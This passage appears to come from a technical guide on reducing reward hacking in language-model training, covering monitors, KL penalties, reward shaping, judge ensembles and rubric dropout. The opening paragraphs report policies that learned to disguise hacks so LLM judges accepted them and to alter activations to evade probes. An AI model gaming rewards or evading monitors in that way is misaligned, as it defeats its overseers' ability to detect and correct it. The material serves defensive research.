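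In the coding task, simple penalties mostly failed. The policies learned to present their hacks in ways the judge tended to accept, or to change their activations so that the probe missed the hacks. The researchers also simulated monitors whose mistakes were random. The real monitors were at least 70% accurate before training, but even a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well, because its random mistakes followed no pattern that a policy could learn.

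A 90% accurate monitor of this kind can make hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt. Passing the tests earned 3.0 and a program that compiled earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3.0, a hack that the monitor catches 90% of the time earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, and that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the time, earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25. But if the policy finds a kind of hack that the monitor never catches, hacking earns the full 3.5.

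Tricks learned against one judge also worked on others. The accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A reference judge can therefore be misled even if it doesn't affect the reward, which is another reason to have people read some outputs.

Flagging more outputs, using a more capable judge and including easier prompts made the monitors more effective. So did discarding the outputs the probe flagged instead of penalising them, which gave the policy less information about how to avoid the probe. In the medical task, both monitors then reduced agreement with mistaken guesses to the level of a model trained without the incentive to agree, and lowered accuracy by about one point or less. In the biography task, the judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points and the probe by only 9. Very heavy penalties caused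 a different failure, in which the policy gave almost only wrong answers. This happened in four in ten runs with the harshest version.

### How far a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty is the usual defence when a developer doesn't know how the policy will exploit the reward. But in Wong and colleagues' experiments on hard coding problems, the policy learned to hack in every unmonitored run despite the penalty. A stronger penalty can prevent more hacking, but it also limits real improvement.

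Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured how much the penalty lowers quality. They trained policies on small preference models and checked them with a much larger one. Preventing a decline with the penalty alone required a β of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. When they combined several preference models, a β of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered it.

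The drawback of a β of 0.2 is that it weakens the effect of every difference in score, including deserved ones. If a good output scores 0.2 above a mediocre one, the best policy multiplies the good output's probability relative to the mediocre one by only 2.7, compared with about 500 million at a β of 0.01.

### Reward shaping

*Reward shaping* changes the score before training uses it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that extreme scores from a preference model are the least trustworthy. They therefore use:

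r_shaped = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r is the output's score and r_ref is the score of a reference output for the same prompt. The reward is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when the output leads by two points and 0.99 when it leads by five. Extending the lead beyond five adds less than 0.01, so training does little to push the policy further.

They tested this with PPO, an older training algorithm in which a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the reward. After one pass through the data, a judge preferred the policy trained on raw scores to the starting model 0.1% of the time, adjusted for length. The shaped reward raised this to 70.8%. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest seen so far, gave 67.0%, and cutting off extreme scores gave 0%.

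Reward shaping helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no critic that extreme rewards could destabilise. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which undoes much of the shaping. Rubric rewards already lie between 0 and 1, so shaping is mainly useful when PPO trains a model on rewards from a preference model.

### Combining several scorers

An *ensemble* combines several scorers so that a policy has to exploit errors in more than one to get a high reward. Coste and colleagues trained five preference models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

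Suppose three judges give the hedged fabrication 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The mean is 0.67, so two judges that miss the fabrication can outweigh one that catches it. The minimum is 0.2. The third method, with λ at 0.5, gives 0.61, which is only slightly below the mean because variances are small when scores lie between 0 and 1. A developer using this method with rubric scores would need a larger λ.

The researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 outputs, true quality still declined when they averaged the ensemble's scores, but not when they took the minimum score or penalized variance. Final quality with an ensemble was up to about 75% higher than the average with a single preference model. With PPO, taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL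 penalty.

Combining language model judges may help less, because they often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. As a rough guide, if each judge fails to spot an exploit 10% of the time, two independent judges would both miss it 1% of the time, while nine independent judges would all miss it one time in a billion.

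### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion is rewarded every time. All outputs in a group must be scored on the same remaining criteria, or their scores would not be comparable. *Rubric Dropout* tested this method on models of three sizes. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

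| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak score in medicine and raised it slightly in science, but it made the later decline smaller in both. It is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training. Dropping 60% of the criteria in the medical run gave a late score half a point lower than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the outputs in a group also gave a lower late score (27.0) than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

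The researchers suggest an explanation based on noise. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, an output's average lead over its group shrinks by the same factor whatever the lead consists of, and GRPO removes that factor. But the variance of the lead is:

f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

The sum covers all criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and δ is how far the output is ahead of its group on that criterion. With f at 0.5, a lead of 1 has a variance of 0.25 if it comes from a single criterion and 0.025 if it is spread evenly over ten. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a much noisier signal than a general improvement, so the model should learn the trick more slowly. The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established cause.

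Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If two criteria both reward a disclaimer, dropping each one independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and this version did better in both subjects at every model size, though each setting had only one training run.

### Signs of trouble and what to do

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
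|---|---|---|
| A bad probe scores above a good one before training | Scorer error, or the wrong target text | Change the scorer or target, then repeat the probes |
| A known trick already earns about two rewards per step | The policy is likely to learn it soon | Correct the judge, and use fewer prompts that the policy nearly always fails |
| The training reward rises while the reference score stalls or falls | Reward hacking | Return to the saved model with the best reference score, and read the outputs that gained most reward |
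| Judges using the rubric prefer the new policy, but judges without it prefer the old one | Specification error | Attack and repair the rubric before training again |
| Most groups have equal rewards | The scorer is too easy, too strict or too coarse | Change the difficulty of the prompts or use finer criteria |
| Answers contain more claims, copied text or stock phrases | Padding or copying | Penalise unsupported additions, and give no credit for copied or empty sentences |
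| A monitor flags fewer outputs, but people still find hacking | The policy has learned to evade the monitor | Return to an earlier model and use a stronger monitor, or discard flagged outputs instead of penalising them |
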